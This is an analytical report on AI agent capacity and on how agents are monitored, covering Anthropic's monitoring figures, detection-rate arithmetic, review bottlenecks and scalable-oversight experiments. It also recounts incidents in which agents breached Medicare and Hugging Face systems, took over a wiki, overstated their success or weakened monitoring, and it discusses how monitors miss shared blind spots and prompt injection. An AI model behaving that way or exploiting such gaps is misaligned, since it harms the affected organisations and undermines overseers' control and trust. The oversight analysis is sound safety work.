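Counting tokens instead of hours gives a range of mostly lower estimates. An agent that writes 30 tokens a second without a break produces about 18 million a week. GPT-5 used between 0.8 million and 8 million tokens to do a day's worth of software work, so 18 million tokens would cover between 2.3 and 23 working days, or the weekly output of 0.5 to 4.5 employees. The hours-based figure of 4.2 is near the top of this range, and a real agent would write fewer tokens because it spends part of its time reading and waiting for tools.

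Speed also varies greatly between tasks. 01.me's *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026) argues that an estimated 6.8 million digital employees could produce as much code and as many documents as 68 to 680 million people. On ordinary desktop software, with its menus and loading times, an agent is no faster than a person and may be slower. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 72.7% of the tasks on OSWorld, a test of computer use, compared with 72.4% for people, but agents took 1.4 to 2.7 times as many steps as the tasks needed.

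Agent hours also can't always be added together. If an agent fails at a 16-hour task, a thousand copies of it may fail too, because copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. The hardware could supply more hours of work than all 100 million US knowledge workers do, but much of that work would need correcting before anyone could use it, as happened when Epoch AI tested agents on its own tasks.

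### Who would pay for them

Li and Bye calculated that selling 20% of this computing power at current prices would bring in $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year, well above the roughly $1 trillion they projected from recent fivefold growth.

The 20% that Li and Bye call conservative is close to recent practice. Five leading developers probably had a little under a fifth of the world's running AI chips available for inference at the end of 2025. Other companies also serve paying users, so the total share was probably higher.

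The revenue range and the range of 30 to 60 million agents for Fable 5 both span a factor of two. If both ranges describe the same agents, each agent would bring in about $440,000 a year, or $50 an hour. This is plausible as a list price, since OpenAI's research staff used at least $38 of computing per hour of agent time. At $50 an hour, $1 trillion a year would pay for only 2.3 million agents running nonstop, which would work as many hours as about 10 million employees.

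The $2.6 to $5.3 trillion looks much less plausible as a forecast of what companies will earn. Each chip in the 20% would have to bring in between $390,000 and $800,000 a year, so a $30,000 chip would earn back its price within a month. Actual earnings are far lower. Stewart puts Anthropic's annualised revenue at $65 billion in October 2026, and Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts the company's spending on computing at close to $40 billion a year. Even if only half of that spending served customers, Anthropic earned little more than $3 for each dollar spent serving them.

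Several things could explain the gap. Much of today's hardware is older and serves far fewer agents per chip. The estimate is based on every chip being busy all the time, but demand rises and falls during the day. Subscribers also often pay less than the list price. The estimated number of top-tier agents per chip may also be too high.

The revenue forecast is also uncertain. In Stewart's figures, Anthropic and OpenAI had combined annualised revenue of $105 billion. If that grew fivefold a year, it would reach about $790 billion by the end of 2027, and other developers could supply much of the gap between that and $1 trillion. With threefold annual growth, it would reach only about $410 billion.

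### Glut, lower prices or more research

If the supply of agents outgrew demand, prices would probably fall before many chips sat idle. A GB300 uses a little under a kilowatt in Nvidia's test. If cooling and other equipment double this and electricity costs 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, running the chip costs about 15 cents an hour. Once a company owns the chip, it gains by selling agent time at almost any price above that, even if it never recovers what it paid. Buyers would get cheap agents, while the companies that had borrowed to build data centres would lose money. Those companies would then order fewer chips, and the number of agents would grow more slowly a year or two later.

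Duane McMullen, commenting on Li and Bye's article, objected to their use of current prices when prices were falling by about half every quarter. If prices fell for five more quarters at Roodman's rate of 47% a quarter, $50 an hour would become about $2. A trillion dollars would then buy 55 million concurrent agents of today's quality. Even with more efficient models, 20% of the chips could run only about 26 to 51 million agents of Fable 5's quality. The apparent glut would become a slight shortage even if customers spent the same amount.

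That calculation applies to buyers who are satisfied with today's agents. Those who always want the newest model may keep paying roughly today's prices, so their spending would buy far fewer agents.

Developers could also use spare chips for training and experiments, which would produce no immediate revenue but could lead to better models that customers would pay more for. Developers might also let agents reason for longer or try a task several times, which would use up computing power without raising the number of agents. We can't tell from the number of chips alone which of these uses will dominate.

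In 2026, Epoch AI expected demand for tokens to outgrow supply, which would raise the price of the best models and push everyday users towards smaller ones. It also expected efficiency gains to soften the effect on those users, because future small models should match the best models of 2026. The best models could therefore be scarce even while a very large number of cheap agents run on smaller ones.

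### Agents in use in 2026

TechNode's *China’s active AI agents could reach 197 million by 2030, report says* (2026) cites an industry report that found 4.95 million active agents in China in 2026. To reach 197 million by 2030, that number would have to grow about 2.5-fold a year. This is much slower than the recent growth in the number of agents the world's chips could run, which rose 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026.

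An active agent may not run all the time. If each of the 4.95 million ran for an hour a day, an average of about 206,000 would be running at once. The number of accounts is an even looser measure of concurrent agents. Li and Bye count a session of Meta's personal agent, Muse, as an agent only while it runs, so ten million accounts each used for 15 minutes a day would average about 104,000 concurrent agents. Counts can also be too low, because a bank may count its customer-service agent as one product while it handles 500 conversations at once.

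The market research firm IDC (2025) separates agents from assistants and advisors. Companies use these words loosely, so a survey will find many more agents if it counts every chatbot in an office program than if it counts only software that can act by itself.

Token counts show more directly how much work agents do. *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode* (Downing, 2026) reports that agents on OpenRouter used 7.3 trillion tokens, compared with 1.4 trillion for human users. Most of the agents' tokens were text they had already read, so the gap exaggerates how much more they accomplish. Output tokens exclude this rereading. According to vLLM (2026), a project that develops software for running models, OpenAI's coding agent Codex produced 64% of the combined output of Codex and ChatGPT among OpenAI's enterprise customers in June 2026. That share doesn't measure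 how many employees used Codex, because a few programmers can account for most of the tokens.

OpenAI's research staff, who use agents heavily, averaged about 0.74 concurrent agents each over a whole week. If all 100 million US knowledge workers used agents as much, they would keep 74 million running at once, which is within Li and Bye's range for top models. But at the staff's average of at least $940 per working day, this would cost more than $240,000 per worker a year, or $24 trillion in total. Demand could reach that scale only if agents got much cheaper or most people used cheaper models.

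### What slows adoption once the chips exist

A company can rent a thousand agents in an afternoon, but putting them to work takes longer. Someone has to give them access to the company's files and programs, decide what they may change, and write down procedures that employees know from experience. Older software may be usable only through the screen, where agents lose their speed advantage. Much of this work is specific to each company, so doing it for one customer makes it only slightly cheaper for the next.

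Reliability limits which tasks are worth handing over to agents. The best agent can do 15.8% of the Center for AI Safety's freelance projects well. A business that could predict which ones could save a lot of money, but without that prediction, checking every project may cost as much as the agent saves.

Rare mistakes can matter more than the average quality of the work, since a company is generally responsible to its customers for what its agents do. If an agent saves $20 on each insurance claim but makes a $30,000 error on one claim in a thousand, its errors cost an average of $30 per claim, so the company loses money even though the agent handles 99.9% of claims correctly. Cheaper tokens barely help. The company needs a lower error rate, a way to catch the expensive errors, or an insurer that will cover them at a reasonable price.

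Even reliable agents may save little time until a company reorganises the work around them. If drafting takes 40% of the time needed to settle a claim and agents draft ten times as fast, settling the claim takes only 36% less time. The remaining delays include waiting for a signature or a reply from the customer. To gain much more, the company has to change who approves what, and employees and regulators may object.

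IDC expected this process to take many years. In February 2025, it forecast that applications led by agents, or consisting entirely of them, would make up 5% of business applications in 2027, 25% in 2029 and 60% in 2031. The forecast predates the rapid spread of coding agents in 2026 and may be too slow for software companies. It also counts applications rather than running sessions, so a few heavily used applications could occupy a large share of the chips long before most businesses had changed how they work.

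## How Anthropic supervised 30,000 agents at once

AI developers hand far more work to agents than most businesses do, and Anthropic has published figures on how it supervises its agents. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) covers how much of the company's AI research and development is done by AI, how well the company oversees its agents, and how it divides its computing power. About 30,000 agents were running at once on the most-used internal platform alone in August 2026, according to a detailed Korean summary, *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* (Park, 2026).

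If that number was typical of the month, the agents ran for about 5 million hours a week, equal to the hours of 126,000 full-time employees. These agents are a tiny fraction of the tens of millions that chips shipped through 2027 could run. But Anthropic's figures also include how much of the agents' activity people checked, which can't be estimated from chips.

### How much of the work Claude led

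Anthropic grades its R&D work by how large a part its model Claude plays. In August, Claude led 26% of the work and at least collaborated with people on over 90%, including that 26%. None of the work reached the top grade, full autonomy. Wheatley (2026) explains in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* that an AI that leads makes more consequential decisions, such as which direction to take research, than one that collaborates. The grading involves an AI judge, so Park lists an outside check of that judge among the things needed to verify the 26%.

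Someone who collaborates with an agent sees much of its work as it happens, but most of the 30,000 agents probably had no human collaborator. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August, interactive agents worked six hours for every hour that employees worked. At that ratio, even 10,000 employees working 40 hours a week would account for only 2.4 million interactive agent hours a week. That is less than half of the 5 million hours on the main platform, though that total would be lower if 30,000 was a brief peak.

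Employees can't keep up even with the agents they work with directly. Wilmers and colleagues calculate that non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents write. Some employees now build tools that show what their agents are doing. *An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that 80% of delays in Claude sessions come from agents waiting for human input. Anthropic therefore needs software to select the small part of the activity that a person should look at.

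### Checking before and after an action

A monitor can check an action before the agent carries it out and block it if it looks dangerous. This can prevent harm, but the agent has to wait for the answer, and every false alarm interrupts legitimate work. The check must therefore be fast and rarely block harmless actions.

Anthropic's public coding product, Claude Code, originally asked users to approve commands and file changes. Users approved 93% of the requests, and Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) describes how people stop paying close attention after clicking "approve" many times. In auto mode, AI classifiers make most of these decisions instead.

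The classifiers seem to catch dangerous commands much better than tired users do. *Approval is not oversight* (2026), a blog post by the software vendor Unless, reports on a later Anthropic trial with 1,053 paid testers, in which people caught 13.6% of dangerous commands and the automated check caught 89%. The testers were approving a stream of mostly harmless requests while trying to do something else. A reviewer with only a few suspicious cases and time to read them should do better, so sending people fewer cases can improve oversight if the software picks the right ones.

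The other kind of check happens afterwards, when a monitor reads the record of what an agent did. The monitor has more time and can consider the whole task rather than one step, but it can't prevent harm that has already happened. Reviewing the record sooner still limits the damage, so Anthropic also measures the delay before a review.

Such a check can also rank cases for people to review. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes an Anthropic system in which Claude assesses each customer conversation right after it responds. Claude names the type of harm, gives a priority score and explains the reason in one sentence. This takes little extra computation because the chips already hold the conversation in memory and Claude writes only a few more tokens. Monitoring of this kind would use only a small part of the computing power available for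 agents.

### From a billion decisions to 50 cases a week

Park reports that in August, monitors covered 100% of the actions of Anthropic's internal agents, blocked 0.002%, and passed about 50 cases a week to people. Other accounts of the measurements add that the monitors handled more than a billion decisions that month. Some of these accounts describe the 0.002% as the share of decisions flagged rather than blocked. A flag may only lead to a closer look, whereas a block stops the action.

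The table uses exactly one billion decisions and 0.002%, and converts 50 cases a week into a total for the 31 days of August.

| Stage | Number in August 2026 | Share of all decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor makes a decision | 1 billion | 100% |
| Monitor blocks or flags it | 20,000 | 1 in 50,000 |
| A person reviews a case | about 220 | about 1 in 4.5 million |

People therefore reviewed about one case for every 90 blocks or flags, if all the cases came from those blocks and flags. Some may have come from checks of past activity instead.

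The last row also mixes cases with decisions, and one case can include many decisions. If a reviewer read 1,000 decisions to understand each case, people saw about 220,000 decisions, or one in 4,500. Employees also looked at some of their own agents' work, which these figures leave out. The figure of one in 4.5 million therefore understates how much people saw, but it fairly reflects how selective the central review was.

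With 30,000 agents running all month, there was about one human review for every 100,000 hours of agent time. If each review took an hour, the reviews would have required slightly more than one full-time employee. At the illustrative ratio from the start, one hour of review for every 100 hours of agent time, Anthropic would have needed about 1,260 full-time reviewers. So Anthropic has shown that a company can run tens of thousands of agents with very little central human review, but whether that much review is enough depends on what the monitors miss.

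### Why a low flag rate is hard to interpret

A monitor flags few actions if the agents behave well, but also if it fails to recognise bad behaviour. The number of flags is

flags = bad actions × detection rate + harmless actions × false-alarm rate

and Anthropic's figures give only the left-hand side and the total number of actions. They do limit the false-alarm rate. Even if every one of the 20,000 blocks was a mistake, the monitors wrongly stopped only one harmless action in 50,000. They put no such limit on the number of bad actions missed.

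Suppose instead that all 20,000 blocks were correct. The number of missed bad actions then depends entirely on the detection rate:

| Share of bad actions that monitors catch | Bad actions missed in August |
|---|---|
| 99% | 200 |
| 89% | 2,500 |
| 50% | 20,000 |
| 10% | 180,000 |

If only a tenth of the blocks were correct, the numbers in the right-hand column would be a tenth as large. The same flag rate is consistent with anything from a few dozen missed problems to well over a hundred thousand, though many of the missed actions might do little harm.

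The rate also looks low because it is measured per decision. A session contains many decisions, and one bad decision can spoil the whole session. If a session has 100 decisions, blocking 0.002% of decisions could affect one session in 500.

Evidence from other coding agents suggests that serious problems are at least that common in some settings. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, a study for the research organisation Transluce, Zhang (2026) used an AI judge to look for two kinds of misconduct in about 8,600 real sessions. In a public collection of sessions, agents seriously overstated their success in 1.8% and weakened monitoring or review without permission in 1.9%. In Transluce's own sessions, the rates were 0.1% and 0.0%. Differences in users, tasks and models could explain this gap, so we can't use an outside rate to estimate how many problems Anthropic's monitors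 should have found. Overstating success may also never trigger a block, because it happens in what an agent writes to its user.

A system can also record few flags because nobody turned the screening on. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's misuse classifiers did not run on conversations on the platforms it used to collect human feedback. About 50,000 people had access, and the system did not record flagged conversations or send them for review. A different system monitors Anthropic's internal agents, but this gap is a good reason for outsiders to check a claim of 100% coverage.

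Even with complete coverage of Anthropic's own systems, the public would not learn what agents running elsewhere had done. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The models were running without their cyber safeguards in an outside company's test environment, which was supposed to be closed off from the internet but wasn't. The UK AI Security Institute reported another incident from its own testing.

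### The error rates that would settle it

Judging whether 50 human reviews a week are enough requires at least three numbers: the share of serious problems that the monitors catch, the share of those that the ranking sends to a person, and the share of those that the person recognises. Multiplying them gives the share of all serious problems that people identify. For example, hypothetical rates of 89%, 94% and 90% would give about 75%. A block can still prevent harm even if nobody reviews it.

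The published figures don't include these rates. Park says outside verification would need, among other things, the detection rate for known misbehaviour and independent third-party tests. Without that detection rate, the measurements show how much the monitors looked at and how often they stepped in, but not how well they catch misbehaviour.

Anthropic has published detection rates for some of its other systems, and they vary a lot. The self-assessment of customer conversations caught 78% of those that a stronger classifier flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with false alarms on 1% of harmless conversations. Because the stronger classifier is also an AI, these rates don't account for harmful conversations that both missed. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* estimates that an automated review of every code change would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents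 on the company's website. That is useful for a tool that takes little human time, but it would still have missed most of the bugs.

The false-alarm rate also has to be much lower for agents than for conversations. At a 1% rate, a billion decisions would produce 10 million false alarms, 500 times the total number of blocks. A developer can reduce false alarms by requiring stronger evidence before the monitor acts, but the monitor will then usually miss more real problems.

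Anthropic could not measure how many harmful decisions it missed just by having people read a random sample of unflagged ones. If one unflagged decision in 100,000 were seriously harmful, there would be about 10,000 a month, but a team checking 50 a week would find one every 38 years on average. Reading whole sessions would be more efficient, though each case would take longer.

Testing the monitors on known examples of misbehaviour takes far less work. If they catch all of 300 independent test cases, the tester can be 95% confident that they miss no more than about 1% of similar cases. Showing that they miss no more than 0.1% takes about 3,000 cases. At a 0.1% miss rate, about 10 of the 10,000 harmful decisions in the example would get through each month. The result applies only to problems that resemble the tests, so the test writers need to be independent and imaginative.

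A second check helps most if it makes different mistakes from the first. Two monitors that miss 11% and 22% of problems will together miss only 2.4% if their errors are independent, but 11% if the second misses everything the first does. Overlapping errors are a particular concern when both monitors, and the agents they watch, come from the same family of models.

Developers also need to repeat the tests for each new model, because the UK AI Security Institute found in December 2026 that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

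### Computing power for safety research

Anthropic used 6% of its AI R&D computing power for safety research in the week from 13 to 20 July 2026, according to Park. If Anthropic split its total computing power roughly evenly between R&D and serving customers, as OpenAI did in 2025, safety research got about 3% of the total. That week may have been unusual, because one large training run can change the shares.

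Safety research got 12% of the computing power used for AI-led R&D. Measured by computing power, AI led about twice as large a share of safety research as of R&D in general. This lets a few safety researchers get more done, but it also means that the work meant to make agents safer increasingly needs supervision itself.

Neither percentage measures how much computing power Anthropic uses to monitor its agents, and the result depends on what counts as safety research. For example, work on making a model follow instructions more reliably can make it both safer and more useful. Park suggests that companies publish their definitions with the figures and let outsiders rerun the classification on a random sample. Anthropic considers computing power one of the easiest inputs to AI research to verify, so agreeing on definitions may be harder than verifying how much was used.

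### The plan for outside verification

Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several independent organisations about as much access to its systems and data as its own risk teams have. They would verify safety practices, report incidents and track measurements such as these. With that access, they could test the monitors on known misbehaviour and publish the detection rate, which would be more informative than confirming the 0.002% figure.

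How much the public learns will depend on what evaluators are allowed to publish. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR reviewed part of Anthropic's August risk report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They had access only to the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed their review, though it removed nothing. They expect later work to have different terms. METR had much better access when it assessed research acceleration a few weeks later, but Anthropic then withheld most of the key evidence from publication. METR had the right to tell readers that evidence had been withheld and whether its conclusions depended on it.

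Money is a smaller concern in METR's case. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from the companies, although they give it free use of their models. METR still needs the companies' consent for access.

Verified detection rates would matter even more if developers made their own progress depend on them. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that companies agree on limits to model capability and not cross each one until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomes the idea on Anthropic's behalf but sees drawbacks in the proposed measure of capability. The proposal also needs a measure of monitoring. A low flag rate would be a bad choice, because a company could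 meet the target by making its monitors less sensitive.

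## How fast the need for review could outgrow the people who do it

Anthropic built software to monitor its own agents, but elsewhere the main supervisor is often the person who gave the agent its task. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes how these people behave, based on millions of interactions with Claude Code and with agents that customers built on the company's models.

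### What users do as they gain experience

From late 2025 to early 2026, Claude Code asked users to approve each action unless they changed the settings. People who had used it fewer than 50 times let it run without any approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, users did this over 40% of the time. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions.

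Anthropic infers that experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but most of the reasons they gave for interrupting had little to do with safety. The most common were to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%) and to stop an agent that was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Users who interrupt to get better code may still miss a dangerous command.

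People were also less involved in harder tasks. They had some part in 87% of the actions that customers' agents took on the simplest tasks, but only 67% on complex ones. The true figures are probably lower, because Claude classified the actions and sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask a question more than twice as often as users interrupted it, but these questions help only with problems that Claude detects.

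Reviewers also become less attentive over a session. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the paid testers who caught 13.6% of dangerous commands overall blocked about 17% early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. In ordinary use, people approve 97% of requests for a single action but reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before starting work. People seem to check more carefully when there are fewer decisions and each one is worth reading.

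### Code review when AI writes most of the code

At most software companies, a programmer submits a change as a "pull request", and a colleague reads it before it is merged into the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracks 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at one company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year.

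The company didn't reach the target until the tenth month. Total pull requests grew to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold.

| Share of pull requests that received | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An AI review | 19% | 84% |

If these shares cover the same period as the growth in volume, the number of pull requests that no person reviewed grew ninefold. The number that received a written human comment, a sign of careful review, grew about 1.7-fold, hardly more than the number of reviewers. The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while approvals without a comment roughly doubled.

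Code quality did not visibly suffer. The share of changes that developers later had to undo fell slightly, so the AI reviewers may have caught the important bugs, or the company may have been reviewing more than it needed to. But developers undo a change only when someone notices a problem, and a security flaw can go unnoticed for years. The company also gave staff unlimited use of AI tools, so its experience is probably more extreme than most.

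In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), a survey of code reviewers, 77.8% said they had more pull requests to review now that AI-written ones are common, and 57.7% called the increase moderate or significant.

Adding an AI reviewer can create more work for people. GitHub introduced one in February 2025, and *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (Xu, Medappa and Tunc, 2026) compared 689 open-source maintainers (the people who decide which changes a project accepts) who used it with 1,902 who did not. After adopting it, maintainers reviewed about 10% more pull requests, with 14% more comments on each.

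Submissions from people jumped at first and later fell below those of the comparison group, while submissions from automated accounts kept rising. Fast feedback seems to have encouraged more submissions, and a person still had to make the final decision on each. But maintainers chose when to adopt the reviewer, so some may have adopted it because they already expected more work. Most of the automated accounts followed fixed rules, so the effect could be different for projects that receive a lot of work from AI agents.

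### How many reviewers the agents would need

The chips shipped through 2027 could run enough agents to supply the working hours of 140 to 700 million employees. If every hour of agent time needed three minutes of human checking, those agents would need 7 to 35 million full-time reviewers. The three minutes is only an illustration, since nobody has measured how much checking an average agent needs, and the number of reviewers changes in proportion to it.

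| Human checking per hour of agent time | Reviewers for the hours of 140 million employees | Reviewers for the hours of 700 million employees |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 23 million | 117 million |
| 3 minutes | 7 million | 35 million |
| 36 seconds | 1.4 million | 7 million |
| 1 second | 39,000 | 194,000 |
| 0.036 seconds | 1,400 | 7,000 |

The last row is about what Anthropic's central review of its own agents comes to, if each case takes an hour.

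Three minutes is not enough to read what an agent writes in an hour. At 30 tokens a second, an agent produces about 81,000 words an hour, which would take a person reading 250 words a minute more than five hours to read. In three minutes, the reviewer could read about 750 words, perhaps a summary and one or two passages. Real agents write fewer than 81,000 words an hour, but the reviewer would still see only a small part of the work.

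Even 7 million reviewers would be a very large new occupation, equal to about 7% of US knowledge workers. They would also have to understand the work they review, and a person who can check a tax return may be unable to check a chip design.

### How the gap grows each year

The world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026. If agent activity grows that fast and the number of reviewers grows 1.2-fold a year, the share of activity that people can check falls by a factor of about 3.8 a year (4.6 ÷ 1.2). In general,

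yearly change in the share checked = growth in reviewers × growth in what each can check ÷ growth in agent activity

The table assumes that people can initially check everything that needs checking. The 1.2 is a guess at how fast employers could add qualified reviewers.

| Growth in agent activity | Growth in reviewers | Growth in what each can check | Share checked after 1 year | After 3 years |
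|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.6-fold | 1.2-fold | none | 26% | 1.8% |
| 2.6-fold | 1.2-fold | none | 46% | 10% |
| 4.6-fold | 1.2-fold | 2-fold | 52% | 14% |
| 2.6-fold | 1.2-fold | 2-fold | 92% | 79% |
| 8-fold | 1.2-fold | none | 15% | 0.3% |

In the second row, activity grows only as fast as raw computing power did. In the last row, better algorithms also let each chip run more agents. Slower growth and more productive reviewers together nearly close the gap, but neither is enough alone. To hold the share steady in the first row, reviewers would have to cut the time they spend on each agent-hour from three minutes to 47 seconds after one year and to about 3 seconds after three years.

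The formula fits the software company fairly well. Pull requests there grew 3.1-fold and reviewers 1.5-fold, so the share receiving careful review should have fallen by a factor of about 2.1. The share with a written human comment fell by a factor of 1.9. But the company found its extra reviewers among its own developers, which it can't keep doing every year.

Agent activity may also grow more slowly than capacity. The industry forecast for China implies that the number of active agents there will grow about 2.5-fold a year, and companies need time to put agents to work. But agents may take on riskier tasks as they improve, and each hour of their work would then need more checking.

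Reviewing a falling share of sessions matters more for some purposes than for others. A company can estimate how often its agents go wrong from a large enough random sample, however many agents it runs. If a random sample of 3,000 sessions contains no serious problem, the rate is probably below about 0.1%, whether the total is a million sessions or a billion. But at a rate of 0.1%, a billion sessions would include a million bad ones, and the sample would not prevent them.

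### Using AI to check AI

The main reply to these calculations is that software can do most of the checking. An AI monitor runs on the same chips as the agents and benefits from the same improvements in algorithms, so it gets cheaper along with them. If monitoring takes a tenth as much computing power as the agents, that ratio holds whether there are a thousand agents or a billion.

The computing power needed for automated monitoring looks manageable. If a monitor reads everything an agent reads and writes once, using a tenth as much computing power per token as the agent, monitoring takes about 9% of all inference. If a full-size model also rereads the most suspicious 5%, the total rises to about 13%, and the same chips can run 87% as many agents as they could without monitors. A full-size model that read everything could take up to half of all inference, although reading takes less computing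 power than writing.

AI developers already use models to review what agents do. OpenAI used its GPT-5.4 Thinking model to review tens of millions of interactions by its internal coding agents, according to *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents, Revealing Misalignment Risks*. Anthropic says its automated check in Claude Code uses a small number of extra tokens per action, and it has stopped charging most subscribers for them.

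AI monitors are probably enough where mistakes are easy to undo and the monitor reliably recognises the serious ones. Much coding work is like this, since developers can test a change and reverse it. False alarms, shared blind spots and the need for someone to take responsibility still limit what monitors can do in higher-stakes work.

Suppose monitors wrongly flag one agent-hour in 1,000, and a person needs ten minutes to clear each case. If agents work as many hours as 140 to 700 million full-time employees, clearing the false alarms would take 23,000 to 117,000 full-time reviewers, which is manageable. But false alarms increase with agent activity. If activity grows 4.6-fold a year and the number of reviewers grows 1.2-fold, the false-alarm rate has to fall by a factor of 3.8 every year for reviewers to keep up, without the monitors missing more real problems.

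In Anthropic's trial, the testers and the automated check tended to miss the same dangerous commands. The check allowed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the testers caught only 6 of those 116. They would have caught about 16 if their mistakes had been unrelated to the software's. Adding a distracted person to the automated check therefore raised the catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

AI reviewers may overlap even more. Xu and colleagues cite research by Baumann and colleagues on academic peer review, which found that AI reviewers judged papers more alike than human reviewers did, and that superficial rewriting by AI could raise a paper's score. An agent that learned which wording satisfies one monitor might also satisfy every other monitor built on a similar model.

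Outsiders can exploit a blind spot. The programmer Simon Willison accepts that the automated check is better than constant requests for approval, but worries about prompt injection, in which someone hides malicious instructions in a web page or file that the agent reads. In tests that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 such attacks succeeded against Anthropic's newest models running with the automated check. The tests repeated 72 scenarios ten times each, so attacks could still succeed in as many as 4% of similar scenarios.

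*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports that software developers disagree about human review. Some see it as the bottleneck that keeps companies from benefiting fully from AI, while others want people to remain accountable at every step. An automated monitor can't be dismissed, sued or asked to explain its decision to an injured customer, so some person has to answer for what it lets through. But if that person approves hundreds of changes without reading them, having someone to blame doesn't make the changes any safer.

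### Monitors that are weaker than the agents

A cheap monitor is usually less capable than the agent it watches. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how much this matters by having language models play four games. In each, a guard tries to catch or stop an opponent:

- In Backdoor Code, the opponent hides a flaw in a program, and the guard inspects the code.
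- In Debate, two opponents argue for different answers, and the guard judges who is right.
- In Mafia, a party game, five guards try to work out which player is secretly eliminating the others.
- In Wargames, the opponent plays an AI trying to escape from the company that built it, and the guard plays its monitor.

The researchers rated each model separately as guard and as opponent using Elo scores, the system that rates chess players. The formula is

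chance that the guard wins = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((opponent's score − guard's score) ÷ 400))

They then estimated how these scores rise with a model's general ability, which they also measured on an Elo scale. A model 400 points ahead of another would normally win about ten of every eleven contests. When the model being overseen was 400 points ahead of its overseer in general ability, oversight succeeded an estimated 51.7% of the time in Debate, 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% in Backdoor Code and 9.4% in Wargames.

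These estimates include oversight in stages, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still. Every stage has to succeed, so the chances multiply. If the task favours neither side and the total gap is 400 points, a single check succeeds 9% of the time. If the gap is split into two stages of 200 points, each succeeds 24% of the time, but both succeed only 6% of the time. If the task gives the overseer a 400-point advantage, two stages raise the chance of success from 50% to 58%. Adding stages therefore helps when misbehaviour is easier to catch than to hide, but can otherwise lower the chance of success.

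The low figures are a warning about larger gaps, not a measurement of today's monitors. In the actual Backdoor Code games, even the strongest opponents won little more than half the time against the weakest guards, so the 10% presumably comes from extending the trend to stronger models. More capable models wrote working backdoors more often, but they didn't hide them any better. The programs were also simpler than real software, and acting out an escape in a game is very different from a real escape.

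In Debate, greater capability helped the guards but not their opponents, so the design of the check can matter as much as the size of the capability gap. If a developer keeps an old, cheap monitor while its agents improve, the gap still widens each year. The developer can switch to a newer model, but that model costs more to run, and the developer first needs grounds to trust it.

### What OpenAI's incidents show about delay

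A check after the event is useful only if someone finds the problem and tells the people affected while they can still respond. On 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament to reconstruct what happened next.

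| Stage | Dates | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| From the breach until OpenAI had recorded it | 19 June to 12 August | up to 54 days |
| From the record until OpenAI emailed the agency that runs Medicare | 12 August to 10 September | at least 29 days |
| From the email until the prime minister's office knew | 10 to 19 September | 9 days |

OpenAI found the breach by going back over billions of agent runs. More monitoring could have shortened the first stage. The second stage began once OpenAI knew about the breach, so its length depended on how the company decided whom to tell and when. The length of the third depended on the government. The email went to a public inbox for security tips, where the agency's staff saw it almost 36 hours later during a daily check. A weekend followed, and the staff confirmed the weakness on 15 September.

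The direct harm seems to have been small. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, and SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) quotes the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, as saying much the same about personal information. But the weakness stayed open for 83 days before anyone warned the agency. If agent activity grows 4.6-fold a year, it increases by about 41% in 83 days, so there are more incidents to handle by the time a slow process finishes with the first.

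Other cases show different kinds of delay. In July, OpenAI agents breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. Nolan's *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (2026) reports that other OpenAI agents had taken over a German wiki and used it as a message board, and that the company stayed quiet about it for weeks.

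In September, OpenAI disclosed six more incidents and began introducing a new internal process for reporting safety problems (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). Four more followed in October. OpenAI rated two of these critical, but did not discover or disclose them until months after they happened (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*).

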